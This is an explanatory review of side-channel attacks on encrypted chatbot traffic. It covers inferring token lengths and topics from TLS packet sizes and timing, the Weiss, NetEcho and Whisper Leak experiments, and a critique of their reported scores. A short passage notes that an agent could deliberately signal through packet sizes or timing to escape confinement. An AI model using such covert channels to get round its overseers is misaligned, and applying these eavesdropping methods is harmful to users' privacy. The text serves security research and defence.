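# Traffic analysis side channels in encrypted language model and agent traffic

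## What an observer of encrypted language model traffic can see

Traffic analysis means inferring facts about a communication from the size, timing, direction and endpoints of its messages, without reading them. Language models are exposed to it because most users reach large models over the internet, through a web page, an app or a programming interface. Encryption hides the text sent in both directions, but by default it does not hide the size, timing or direction of each message, or how many messages make up an answer.

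Such a leak is a side channel, an unintended disclosure of information through an observable by-product of a system's normal operation. Here the by-product comes from the ordinary design choice of sending an answer to the user while the model is still generating it.

### One answer, from model to screen

Suppose a user describes a rash to a chatbot, and the whole reply is "See a doctor." The model produces this reply one token at a time, and each token is usually a word or part of a word. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn et al., 2024) gives the example of "tokenize", which a model may split into "token" and "ize". A space usually belongs to the same token as the word after it, and a punctuation mark is usually its own token. The reply is therefore four tokens: "See", " a", " doctor" and the full stop. The way a given model splits text is rarely secret, because the major vendors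 publish their rules for developers who pay to use their models.

A language model generates tokens one at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Carlini and Nasr (2024) note in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that large models often need a noticeable fraction of a second per token. If users had to wait for a long answer to be finished, they would see an empty screen until then. Providers avoid this by streaming, which means sending the response piece by piece while the model is still generating it. Carlini and Nasr list OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies that do this.

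The provider's server sends the answer as a series of small encrypted messages, each containing one token or a few. The user's question usually travels in a single message. An eavesdropper therefore sees one size for the question and a long sequence of sizes for the answer, which is why most of the research is on answers.

An eavesdropper can record a list of packets. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) defines this list as one entry per packet, with its arrival time, length and direction. The table below shows what the list might look like for the rash conversation, using invented numbers. The observer can see the first three columns but not the fourth.

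| Time (milliseconds) | Direction | Size (bytes) | Hidden content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | to the provider | 412 | the question |
| 640 | to the user | 103 | "See" |
| 675 | to the user | 102 | " a" |
| 730 | to the user | 107 | " doctor" |
| 751 | to the user | 101 | "." |

Inter-arrival times are the gaps between consecutive packets, here 35, 55 and 21 milliseconds. Real captures are messier because networks split large messages, merge small ones and add their own traffic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) captured the traffic of 28 commercial models and analyzed the lengths of the encrypted records inside the packets and the gaps between those records.

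### Why the encryption leaves lengths visible

The encryption in question is TLS, the standard protection for web traffic. TLS cuts the data into records and encrypts each one separately. McDonald and Bar Or put the relation between what goes in and what comes out as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the plaintext is the readable message, the ciphertext is its encrypted form and C is a small constant. In the example, let C and the fixed formatting around each token come to 100 bytes together. Subtracting 100 from 103, 102, 107 and 101 gives 3, 2, 7 and 1, the lengths of the four tokens with their spaces. An outsider can learn the fixed part by opening an account and comparing known answers with the traffic they cause. Some of the services that Weiss and colleagues examined resent the whole answer so far with each new token. The sizes would then run 103, 105, 112 and 113, and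 the differences between neighbours would give the same lengths from the second token on.

Different sentences can have the same token lengths. For example, "Try a lotion." is one of the sentences that split into tokens of 3, 2, 7 and 1 characters. An observer therefore has to guess the words from the lengths, and Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to do this.

None of this requires breaking the cipher, which stops outsiders from reading the contents of a record. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, states that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". An appendix adds that traffic analysis is easiest when there are few possible messages to distinguish, as with a server that holds a fixed set of videos, but that it still yields usable information in more complicated cases. A chatbot is one of the more complicated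 cases because the same question can get different answers.

Swapping one cipher for another does not help much. The ciphers in common use with TLS 1.3 combine each byte of text with one byte of a pseudo-random stream derived from the key, then attach a fixed-length tag that exposes tampering. With any of these ciphers, 100 bytes of text become 100 bytes of ciphertext plus the tag. Older designs encrypted in blocks of, for example, 16 bytes and rounded up. Rounding would turn all four messages of the example into 112 bytes, hiding their exact lengths, but an observer could still see the number of messages, their timing and the rough size of longer ones. Longer keys and quantum-resistant algorithms make the content harder to read but do not change the timing or number of messages. Carlini and Nasr's model of the attack assumes a perfect cipher that leaks nothing about content, and gives the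 adversary only the times at which messages arrive.

To hide a message's length, a sender has to add data to it before encrypting it. TLS 1.3 allows this through padding, meaningless bytes that make a message's size reveal less about its content. Padding is optional, and Rescorla leaves when and how much to pad outside the standard, warning that strong defences against traffic analysis will probably add delay and extra traffic. Software does not always offer padding. In March 2026, Mallawa (2026), in *[RFC net-next 1/3] net/tls_sw* proposed adding random padding to the Linux kernel's version of TLS, which had no support for padding records at the time.

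### Who is in a position to watch

The attacker in most of these studies is a passive observer, someone on the network path who records encrypted packets but does not alter or decrypt them. This leaves no trace in the conversation for the user or the provider to notice. Carlini and Nasr write that an attacker could get into this position by running the internet provider, taking over a router along the path, or having a device on the same wireless network. McDonald and Bar Or add governments, and give coffee shop Wi-Fi as an example of a local network.

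These observers differ in what they see and in how many people they see. Someone in a café sees the traffic of customers within range for an hour. An employer sees everything that crosses the office network. If it also manages the laptops, it may have software on them that reads the text directly, without having to infer anything from the traffic. An internet provider sees its subscribers' traffic for months and knows who they are. A state can compel providers to hand over records or can tap the large cables, so it may watch a whole population.

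All of them also depend on identifying which packets belong to a chatbot. The server's network address often reveals this, as does its name, which browsers have traditionally sent unencrypted when opening a connection. In March, *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (RFC Editor, 2026) announced a standard for encrypting the opening message, including the name. Where a service adopts it, an observer can no longer read the name there but can still see the addresses, sizes and times of packets.

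A virtual private network (VPN) wraps a user's traffic in a second layer of encryption as far as the VPN company's server. The café, the employer and the internet provider then see a single stream to that server instead of the chatbot's address. Unless the VPN pads the traffic, that stream still reflects the sizes and timing of the traffic inside it. The VPN company can now see what the internet provider saw before. Beyond its server, the traffic is protected only by TLS and has the same sizes and timing as before, but networks further along can no longer link it to the user by address.

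Tor is an anonymity network that passes traffic through three relays, mostly run by volunteers. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) notes that an internet provider watching a Tor user struggles to separate pages that load at the same time. By the same reasoning, a VPN should hide a chat better when a video call is running at the same time than when the chat is the only traffic.

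### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel leaks information unintentionally. For example, a provider streams tokens so that the reader doesn't have to wait, and this exposes the token sizes. In a covert channel, a sender deliberately passes information through a path not meant for communication, such as by encoding it in the sizes or timing of permitted messages for an outside accomplice to read.

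Padding that obscures a side channel can also create a covert channel. Langley (2015), in *TLS ClientHello Padding Extension*, specified padding for the message that opens a TLS connection. Langley required every padding byte to be zero because a sender could otherwise hide a message in the padding, but acknowledged that the padding's length could still carry a smaller hidden message.

Evidence about side channels is a poor guide to deliberate signalling, and vice versa. A side-channel experiment measures how well a classifier can guess from patterns that arise on their own. A deliberate sender can choose patterns that are easy to tell apart, so signalling could still work even if a classifier fails on ordinary traffic. Deliberate signalling matters for confinement when the sender may be an agent, which is a language model program that carries out a task by calling tools and making network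 requests.

### What the test scores mean

Most experiments in this field produce a score for a classifier, a program that sorts recorded traffic into categories. These scores are easy to misread when the target is rare. In a hypothetical case, an internet provider carries one million chatbot conversations in a day, and 100 of them are about bankruptcy. An observer has a classifier that flags 90% of the bankruptcy conversations and wrongly flags 1% of all others.

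Suppose a program examines 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of which are of the kind sought. It flags 90 of those 100 and 9,999 of the other 999,900. Its recall, the share of conversations of the kind sought that it flags, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are of that kind, is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. Its accuracy is 99%, which is lower than the 99.99% a program would achieve by flagging nothing.

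The cause is the base rate, the share of all traffic that is of the kind sought, here 1 in 10,000. The general relation is

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

If bankruptcy and other conversations were equally common, the same classifier would have a precision of about 99%. A precision of 0.9% is too low to justify accusing anyone, but the classifier can still serve as a first filter. It cuts a million conversations down to about ten thousand, among which bankruptcy conversations are 89 times as common as before. An observer who already suspects a particular person also starts from a much higher base rate than one who monitors a whole country.

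Classifiers usually give each conversation a score, and the observer chooses the cut-off it must reach to count as a hit. With a stricter cut-off, the bankruptcy classifier might flag only 25 conversations, 20 of them correctly, for a precision of 80% and a recall of 20%. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall for every possible cut-off. It ranges from 0 to 100% and summarises precision over all levels of recall.

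Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate of the test set, so an AUPRC measured in one setting is hard to apply to another. McDonald and Bar Or asked each model up to 10,000 questions on their target topic and 11,716 on other subjects. Guessing would score about 46% on a test set with that mix, a little under the 50% they give for a random classifier. In the bankruptcy example it would score 0.01%. An AUPRC of 98% on a nearly balanced set is good evidence that the traffic differs by topic, but an observer cannot tell from it alone what precision to expect when one conversation in ten thousand is of interest.

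If a classifier raises no false alarms on 10,000 unrelated conversations, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. On the hypothetical day, that rate would produce up to 300 false alarms, compared with at most 100 real hits. Claims about detecting very rare topics therefore rest on extrapolation unless the classifier has been tested on a very large set of unrelated conversations.

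Many experiments avoid the base rate by running a closed-world test, in which every example belongs to one of the classes the classifier was trained on, so the classifier only has to pick the best match. Carlini and Nasr's simplest experiment is a closed-world test with two known prompts, so random guessing would be right half the time. An open-world test adds traffic from outside the trained classes, which the classifier has to reject. Closed-world results show that the classes leave different traces, but do not measure how often an observer would be wrong about ordinary traffic.

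### Keystrokes, calls and websites

The same kind of inference worked on other encrypted traffic long before chatbots existed. *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (Song, Wagner and Tian, 2001) studied SSH, a protocol for working on a remote computer, which sent each keystroke in its own packet as it was typed. The gaps between packets revealed about one bit of information per pair of keys, enough to make an exhaustive search for a random password of seven or eight characters some 50 times faster. Carlini and Nasr cite later studies that recovered the language of a conversation and even spoken phrases from encrypted internet calls. The largest body of work is on website fingerprinting, which tries to identify the site someone visits through Tor or a VPN. Liu and colleagues put its closed-world accuracy at 91 to 98%. Tor sends data in cells of a fixed size, about 512 bytes,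 so this success depends on the direction and timing of traffic. Accuracy often fell under realistic conditions, with several tabs open, pages that change and a long list of sites to watch for. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) cites a study on real Tor traffic in which accuracy passed 95% for five popular sites but dropped below 80% for 25. The latest large test had stronger results. Shadbeh and colleagues combined automated visits to chosen pages with a background of real Tor traffic and reached a precision of 95.6% at a recall of 92.2%. They argue that the earlier study put its attacker at a disadvantage by training on whole domains instead of single pages. But their test had only ten background visits for each monitored one. If all the false alarms came from background traffic, the false-alarm rate was about 0.4%. If only one visit in ten thousand were to a monitored page, about 2%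 of the visits flagged by the same classifier with the same cut-off would be correct.

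## Experiments that reconstruct text from token lengths

Recovering the wording of a chatbot's answer is harder than website fingerprinting, because nobody can list all the possible answers in advance. Weiss and colleagues published the first attempt in March 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference that August.

Weiss and colleagues examined 15 services in early 2024. Ten exposed the lengths of tokens or small groups of tokens: ChatGPT, OpenAI's marketplace of custom chatbots, OpenAI's API (which lets other software use its models), Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude, and tools from Writesonic, Notion, ClickUp, TextCortex and CKSource. Quora's Poe, Perplexity and CopyAI were doubtful cases, and the leak did not appear in Google's Bard or GitHub's Copilot. Their preprint also listed Cloudflare's Workers AI, which is absent from the final version. Most of the companies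 fixed the leak within a month of hearing from the researchers, so the list is out of date.

### How lengths narrow down a sentence

Weiss and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of inferring words from their lengths with the sentence "She has a ___ and a ___", where the traffic reveals that the first missing noun has four letters and the second has five. They count at least 880 four-letter and 905 five-letter English nouns, which gives 880 × 905 = 796,400 ways to fill the blanks (they misprint the product as 795,600). A third blank with 900 candidates would raise the number to about 717 million. An actual eavesdropper faces a harder problem, because the other words of the sentence are also unknown, and sentences in the study averaged 17.5 tokens.

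The candidates are far from equally likely, however. "She has a cold and a cough" fits the lengths and so does "She has a yurt and a llama", but a chatbot advising a worried parent is much more likely to write the first. The observer is therefore looking for the sentence with the highest value of

p(sentence | token lengths, previous sentence)

which is the probability of the sentence given its token lengths and the sentence before it. Language models are good at estimating probabilities of this kind. Earlier work on search queries had used simpler statistical models that looked back only one word. The previous sentence helps because answers stay on their subject: after a sentence on how to apply an itch cream, the next one may well be about how often to use it. The observer only has a guess at the previous sentence, though, so an early mistake can spread to the rest of the answer.

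Reconstructing the text was easier mainly because chatbots tend to open their answers with stock phrases, and an observer can collect thousands of sample answers from public datasets or by opening an account. Weiss and colleagues trained T5, a small open Google model that can translate between languages, to translate sequences of token lengths into English. They trained one copy on opening sentences and another on the sentences that follow.

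To measure how much the chatbot's style contributed, the researchers trained a second version of their model on ordinary web text. It captured the topic of 5% of opening sentences, compared with 53% for the version trained on the chatbot's own answers. A general-purpose model with no training on token lengths did so for 0.07%. Knowledge of English alone was therefore rarely enough, and an observer needed examples of the chatbot's writing to succeed more often.

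### The data and the success criteria

The training and test answers came from UltraChat, a public collection of 1.5 million conversations in which language models wrote both sides. To build the part on "questions about the world", Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*) had ChatGPT name 30 broad topics, divide each into 30 to 50 subtopics, write ten questions on each subtopic and then write ten more based on each of those. A second set of questions was about the 10,000 people, places and things that Wikipedia articles mention most often.

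Weiss and colleagues used the first answer from each conversation in this part, about 570,000 in all, and held back 10,000 for testing. They dropped a test question if it shared its first eight words with a training question, or if a training question contained all the same words. A reworded version of a training question could pass this filter, and Ding and colleagues' method produces many questions that closely resemble each other. The test therefore measures the success of an observer who has prepared for very similar questions. There is also some doubt about whose style the reconstruction model learned, because Weiss and colleagues attribute the answers to GPT-4 Turbo, while Ding and colleagues name only "ChatGPT Turbo".

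The main measure of success was the cosine similarity between the original sentence and its reconstruction. A separate model converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between the two lists shows how close the meanings are. A score of 1 means they match, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. Weiss and colleagues counted a reconstruction as accurate if it scored above 0.9 and the topic as inferred if it scored above 0.5.

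The 0.5 threshold came from a survey. They showed 100 people 50 sentences with their reconstructions and asked whether the second text revealed the content or topic of the first "in any way". Most participants said yes for pairs scoring above roughly 0.5. This is a reasonable test of whether something private has leaked, but it is a low bar for reconstruction. The scores of some individual sentences make this clear:

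| Original | Reconstruction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| signs and symptoms of depression in young adults | the same, word for word | 1.00 |
| harmful effect of alcohol on liver function | harmful effect of alcohol on sleep patterns | 0.66 |
| foods that help with mental focus and productivity | foods that help with weight loss and inflammation | 0.53 |
| advice for team leaders on balancing needs | advice for film studios on balancing needs | 0.44 |
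| cider in the culture of Normandy | coral bleaching | 0.12 |

The first three count as successes. From the second, the observer would learn that the user had asked about alcohol and health, but would be wrong about which organ. From the third, the observer would learn little except that some foods are good for something.

### How much text came back

Weiss and colleagues accurately reconstructed the opening sentence of 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of the opening sentence in 53%, according to their detailed results. The published abstract presents both figures as results for responses, but accuracy was considerably lower for whole responses.

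| Share of 10,000 test answers | Opening sentence | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Topic inferred (similarity above 0.5) | 52.8% | 38.0% |
| Accurate reconstruction (above 0.9) | 27.1% | 8.8% |
| Every character correct | 12.9% | 1.1% |

The preprint reported slightly higher headline figures, 29% and 55%, which are still cited. *From Models to Services* (2026), a November review, repeats them and applies them to whole responses. Weiss and colleagues defend their focus on the opening sentence on the grounds that it often reveals the confidential topic. This is plausible, because chatbots often restate the question before answering. But a reader who takes 27% as the share of complete answers an eavesdropper could read would overestimate the result about threefold.

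The sentences that came back best were the predictable ones. Weiss and colleagues name four kinds:

- warnings, such as a statement that the assistant has no personal beliefs or no access to current data;
- templates, such as the standard opening of an answer that gives a recipe or travel tips;
- names and set phrases with an unusual pattern of lengths, such as "Yellowstone National Park";
- lists, whose numbering and line breaks leave a recognisable pattern.

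Much of this text contains little that is private. A perfectly recovered disclaimer about being a language model counts toward the score but reveals almost nothing about the user. In other cases the template itself reveals something private, as with the sentence on symptoms of depression. One reconstructed paragraph of advice on self-compassion scored 0.93 and kept most of its numbered headings, although several of the explanations under them were garbled. An employer or a relative could still learn the topic from the headings.

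Details were harder to recover when others of similar length would also fit. For example, "liver function" became "sleep patterns" because both make sense after the same opening. The model also sometimes broke the length constraint, replacing a word with a longer or shorter one that kept the sentence fluent. Wrong reconstructions were therefore as fluent as correct ones, so a reader could not tell from the sentence about coral bleaching that the user had asked about cider.

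The published rates are also closer to recall than to precision. Weiss and colleagues did not measure how often a reconstructed sentence on a given topic, such as divorce, comes from a conversation on that topic.

In one of two more realistic tests, Weiss and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write questions on topics outside UltraChat. The success rate on opening sentences fell from 53% to 28%, so an observer whose model was not trained on a topic does much worse but still recovers some opening sentences. The attack model reproduced one sentence word for word, about the Greek economic crisis and small businesses in Athens, although its training data did not cover the subject.

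The other test used traffic from four live services. Some of these services grouped several tokens into one message, so an observer saw only their combined length. The success rate was 17.7% on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, and 53% on OpenAI's marketplace chatbots at night, when they sent tokens separately. On Copilot, the success rate fell from 41% at night to 30% by day, and the share of accurate reconstructions fell from 17% to 6%. All these figures are again for opening sentences.

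Weiss and colleagues take the Copilot result as evidence that a model trained on one assistant's answers also works on another. The result only partly supports this, because they report that Copilot ran on GPT-4. The method worked on a different product with its own instructions and message format, but the test did not cover a language model from another company. They advise users of their published code to train a new model for other services or topics. The code starts from token lengths instead of captured traffic, because each company formats its traffic differently and changes the format regularly.

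### Recovering the question as well

Weiss and colleagues reconstructed only the chatbot's answers, leaving readers to guess the user's question from them. In *NETECHO* (October 2025), Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried to recover both from services that still leaked some information after the first round of fixes. Their system first sends many questions to the application the victim uses and stores each conversation with its traffic. It then retrieves the stored conversations whose traffic most resembles the victim's, and a language model uses them as references to write an answer that fits the observed lengths. A second model proposes the question behind that answer. The system then adds its best guesses to the store and repeats the process.

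Zhang and colleagues drew the conversations from two existing datasets. One describes synthetic patients, whose symptoms and medical history they turned into diagnostic questions. The other contains contract clauses from US securities filings. In the main experiment, each dataset covered ten categories, such as types of clause. They tested six systems, including DeepSeek's chatbot and API, OpenAI's GPT-4o API and a chatbot built on a GPT model. They tried to recover 100 conversations for each combination of system and dataset, 1,200 in total, and spent about $55 on queries, not counting their own hardware.

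Zhang and colleagues report that NetEcho recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation, with an average success rate of 95%. They scored each text by characters, by words and by cosine similarity. Their figures for recovered information were 65% for medical answers, 80% for medical questions, 80% for legal answers and 55% for legal questions. These roughly match the average of the three scores. The 70% figure is therefore not the share of facts or words recovered, though the results sound much stronger than those of Weiss and colleagues.

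The baseline for this score is the reference texts that NetEcho retrieves before it generates anything. These are real conversations produced by other users or, in this experiment, by the researchers themselves. The same three scores average about 60% for the references across both datasets, compared with 71% after recovery. The table shows two of the scores separately, and the range for recovery runs from the weakest to the strongest of the six systems. Character similarity is Zhang and colleagues' normalised edit distance, defined so that a higher value means a closer match.

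| Text | Cosine, references | Cosine, recovered | Characters, references | Characters, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 0.858 | 0.882–0.955 | 0.320 | 0.326–0.845 |
| Medical questions | 0.943 | 0.937–0.962 | 0.603 | 0.641–0.703 |
| Legal answers | 0.843 | 0.805–0.963 | 0.416 | 0.493–0.940 |
| Legal questions | 0.470 | 0.540–0.580 | 0.312 | 0.442–0.466 |

The medical questions all followed the same form, so even different patients' questions had high cosine similarity, which left almost no room for reconstruction to improve the score. In three of the six systems, the recovered question was slightly less similar to the original than the references were. A score of 0.943 between two different patients' questions mostly reflects their shared form, but a patient's privacy depends on the parts that differ.

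The success rate has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues took the 50% threshold from Weiss and colleagues and applied it to the average of the answer's and the question's scores. They do not make clear whether these scores are cosine similarity alone or all three scores combined, but the references pass on average either way. With cosine similarity, they score 0.90 on the medical data and 0.66 on the legal data. With all three scores combined, they score 0.69 and 0.52. Individual conversations could still fall below the threshold, so the success rate of the references alone could be below 100%. Zhang and colleagues do not report that rate, so it is unclear how much the reconstruction itself contributed to the 95% success rate.

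Part of the baseline similarity between the references and the victim's conversation comes from the leak, though, because NetEcho chose the references by their traffic. A separate classifier used traffic to identify the correct medical category out of ten in 73 to 98% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 10% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues did not include a comparison with references drawn at random from the same dataset, which would have shown how much of the score came from the traffic and how much from the shared form.

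The character scores are better evidence of reconstruction because they depend on getting the wording right. Averaged over the six systems, they rose from 0.32 to 0.49 for medical answers and from 0.42 to 0.77 for legal ones. The scores depended heavily on how finely the traffic divided the text. The chatbot built on a GPT model sent each token separately, and its answers scored 0.845 on the medical data and 0.857 on the legal data. GPT-4o's API, which usually packed two tokens together, scored only 0.474 and 0.493. On the legal data, the API's recovered answers were also further from the originals in meaning than the references had been.

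The legal questions are the clearest test of whether NetEcho can recover what the user wrote, because they varied more than the medical ones, the references were poor, and the reconstruction never used the question's own length pattern. Recovery consistently raised cosine similarity, from 0.470 to between 0.540 and 0.580. If the scale is comparable to that of Weiss and colleagues, this is close to the level at which their reconstruction turned "mental focus and productivity" into "weight loss and inflammation". The observer gets a better idea of the clause's topic without recovering its text.

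Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger legal test with 100 types of clause, some far more common than others. They collected 80,000 sample conversations for $1,000. By the same 50% criterion, they recovered 97.9% and 87.6% of conversations in the two systems tested. The 5% of conversations least like any sample scored lower than the rest but improved by a similar amount over their references. These unusual cases came from the same collection of contract clauses, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar subjects than the test in which Weiss and colleagues' success rate fell to 28%.

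### From prepared datasets to ordinary conversations

Neither study used conversations that people had held for their own purposes. Real use differs from UltraChat's questions about the world in ways that would probably lower the success rates. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. In a sample of English opening requests, 6.3% asked for factual information and 61.9% for creative writing or help with writing. These volunteers are not typical users. *How2Everything* (2026) notes that WildChat's mix of requests is skewed compared with ChatGPT's own, and cites figures showing that specific information, tutoring and how-to advice account for 18.3%, 10.2% and 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations, or only 37% together.

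In another 10.6% of ChatGPT conversations, the user asks for edits or criticism of text they supply. An edited email consists largely of the user's own words, so it is harder to predict from a chatbot's style than an encyclopedic answer is. Weiss and colleagues left out the part of UltraChat that covers such tasks, although they give editing confidential emails as an example of what is at risk.

Their attack also assumes English, which accounted for 53% of turns in WildChat and about 62% in *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 publicly shared conversations. Nothing suggests that other languages are immune, but an observer would need a model trained on them. Weiss and colleagues also tested only the first answer in each conversation, and many conversations continue past it. About 41% of those in WildChat had more than one turn, and those in ShareChat averaged 4.62 turns. Later answers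 may lack the stock openings that were easiest to recover, but the earlier conversation may give the observer useful context. Neither experiment shows which effect is stronger.

UltraChat's questions about the world and Zhang and colleagues' contract clauses also poorly represent the most personal conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that personal use outweighed work and coursework in every country. In about a fifth of conversations, people were mainly expressing themselves instead of asking for information or delegating a task.

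*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) notes the same gap between laboratory and real traffic in website fingerprinting. For text reconstruction, the 53% is best read as what a well-prepared observer could achieve against unprotected traffic in early 2024, and the 28% as a rough estimate for when the preparation misses the topic. However, a determined observer can prepare for the topics that matter to them, and one who wants only the topic can infer it without reconstructing the wording, as McDonald and Bar Or did.

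Prepared data come closest to real use in specialised applications, such as a symptom checker that asks every patient the same questions. An observer could easily collect matching conversations from such an application, and would know most of the text before capturing any traffic. Each patient's privacy would then depend on a few entries in the form. Zhang and colleagues scored only how similar NetEcho's reconstructions were to the original texts. Counting the symptoms it recovered correctly would have measured the loss of privacy directly.

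## Experiments that detect a chosen topic

A classifier can estimate from the sizes and timing of encrypted messages how likely a conversation is to be about a chosen subject, without reconstructing the wording. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, published the best-known test of this method in November 2025. They found that it often worked even on services that send several tokens at once, where an observer cannot measure the length of each token.

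### One question asked a hundred ways

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as the target topic. A language model wrote 100 versions of a question about it, ranging from "Is it a no-no to launder money?" to a request for the penalties under US federal law. They sent each version to 28 commercial models, up to 100 times per model. For background traffic, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions from a public Quora dataset once each, on subjects such as rainbows and coding bootcamps. Cloud machines recorded the traffic, and McDonald said in a December 2025 interview that one machine took about a week to collect the data for one provider.

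Only the target questions were repeated, and providers sometimes store an answer and return it faster when the same question comes in again. A classifier might therefore have learned to recognise stored answers rather than the topic. To prevent this, the researchers inserted extra spaces at random places in every target and background question so that no two queries were identical. They also shuffled the target and background questions together. They set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to a high value so that repeated questions would get varied answers.

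They trained on 80 of the 100 phrasings and tested on the other 20, keeping all repetitions of a phrasing in the same set. They did this five times, choosing the phrasings at random each time. A classifier that had only memorised the traffic from particular sentences would therefore have done badly.

The experiment tested three kinds of classifier. LightGBM combines many small decision trees, and an LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence in order. The third was a version of BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text, adapted by adding vocabulary items for ranges of sizes and times. Each classifier ran on sizes alone, on timing alone and on both, giving nine scores per target model. The headline figure for each target model is the best of its nine scores, where each score is the median of the five trials.

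### Scores from 71% to 100%

The scores are AUPRC, for which random guessing would give about 46% on this test set. Headline scores ranged from 71.2% for Amazon's Nova Lite to 100.0%, after rounding, for Mistral Large. In the table, Groq and Lambda are companies that host other developers' open models, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud service. The last column is the researchers' estimate of the number of tokens in each message.

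| Service | Models | Best AUPRC | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2 | 99.9–100.0% | 1 |
| xAI | 2 | 99.0–99.9% | 1 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 99.0–99.1% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 98.3–99.4% | 1 |
| Groq | 2 | 97.6–99.7% | 1 |
| Lambda | 2 | 97.7–97.8% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 97.1–98.9% | 1 |
| Microsoft Azure | 6 | 76.9–99.9% | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 91.2% | 6.0 |
| Google | 3 | 81.9–84.0% | 17.7–55.8 |
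| Amazon | 2 | 71.2–77.5% | 1–2.2 |

McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models exceeded 98%, but their results show 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. SecurityWeek repeated the count of 17 and called the scores "accuracy", which is a different measure. The correction makes little difference to the main finding that, for most of these services, a classifier could distinguish the traffic of answers about money laundering from that of answers to random questions.

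The differences between services are harder to explain, because scores did not consistently fall as services sent more tokens at a time. Google's low scores suggest that sending text in large pieces hides the topic, but Alibaba's models sent more than four tokens at a time and scored 99%, while Amazon's Nova Pro sent about one and scored 77.5%. The way a service packages its answers also matters, because the same model got different scores on different services. GPT-4.1 mini scored 98.0% on OpenAI's own service and 89.7% on Azure, and GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% and 93.4%. Bar Or pointed out that an observer might therefore have to train a separate classifier for each model.

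Sizes revealed more than timing in most cases. For Mistral Large, sizes alone scored 100.0% and timing alone at most 64.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with 83.4% for timing alone and 78.5% for sizes alone. Bar Or put more weight on timing, saying in the interview that he was surprised by how extremely effective the combination of sizes and timing had been for all the models. Combining them did help with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, where the score rose from about 80% with either one alone to 91.2% with both. For most of the highest-scoring models, adding timing to sizes changed almost nothing.

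In a live demonstration, the classifier's estimate rose close to 1 while the answer was still arriving, so the answer's total length alone cannot explain the result. The classifier probably worked because answers to a hundred versions of one question open in similar ways and cover the same points. In an informal check with no published counts, Bar Or asked separately about money and about laundry machines, and the classifier did not respond to either. Randomness in the answers did not seem to protect them much, since the researchers found no statistically significant change in the score for GPT-4o on Azure across temperatures from 0 to 1.

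### What "100% precision" rests on

McDonald and Bar Or projected how well conversations about money laundering could be detected if there were 10,000 conversations on other topics for each one. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at 5%, 10% and 20% recall, and for eight of these, also at 50% recall.

In its announcement, Microsoft described this as "no false alarms" and said that a government or internet provider could "reliably identify users" who asked about particular sensitive topics. SecurityWeek quoted the phrase "near-zero false positives". In February 2026, the Schneier on Security blog post *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprinted the study's abstract, including the 100% figure, without assessing it.

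The researchers did not test their classifiers on 10,000 background conversations for every target. They measured false alarms on a much smaller test set and scaled up the rate. The paper does not state how many background conversations were in that set, but the published figures make it possible to work out. If a classifier with recall *r* raises *k* false alarms on *N* background conversations, the projected precision is

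precision = r / (r + 10,000 × k / N)

If the researchers held back a fifth of the background questions, as they did with the target phrasings, then N is 2,343. One false alarm would then give a projected precision of 10.5% at 50% recall and 2.3% at 10% recall, and each of these figures appears for four models. At 50% recall, three false alarms would give 3.8% and four would give 2.8%, and both values also appear.

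The typical background test set very probably had 2,343 conversations, a figure the AUPRC scores also support. Twenty phrasings asked 100 times each make 2,000 target conversations, which is 46.1% of a combined test set of 4,343. Random guessing would score about 46.1% on that set, and the least successful classifiers in the study, such as BERT using only timing on DeepSeek's R1, scored between 46.2% and 46.6%. A few of the precision figures do not fit as well, and some models had fewer background conversations because the providers' content filters rejected some questions.

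"100% precision" therefore means that the classifier raised no false alarms in about 2,343 background conversations. One false alarm would have cut the projected precision at 20% recall from 100% to 4.5%. The test could not produce a value between those two, so it was too small to tell an excellent classifier from a mediocre one at this base rate.

Statistics can put a limit on how bad the true rate might be. If the true false-alarm rate were *f*, the chance of seeing none in 2,343 independent conversations would be (1 − f)^2,343. This falls to 5% when f is about 0.13%. A result of zero is thus compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations. At 20% recall the precision would then be

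0.2 / (0.2 + 12.8) = 1.5%

An observer would have to scan 50,000 conversations to catch one about money laundering, and would flag up to 64 others along the way.

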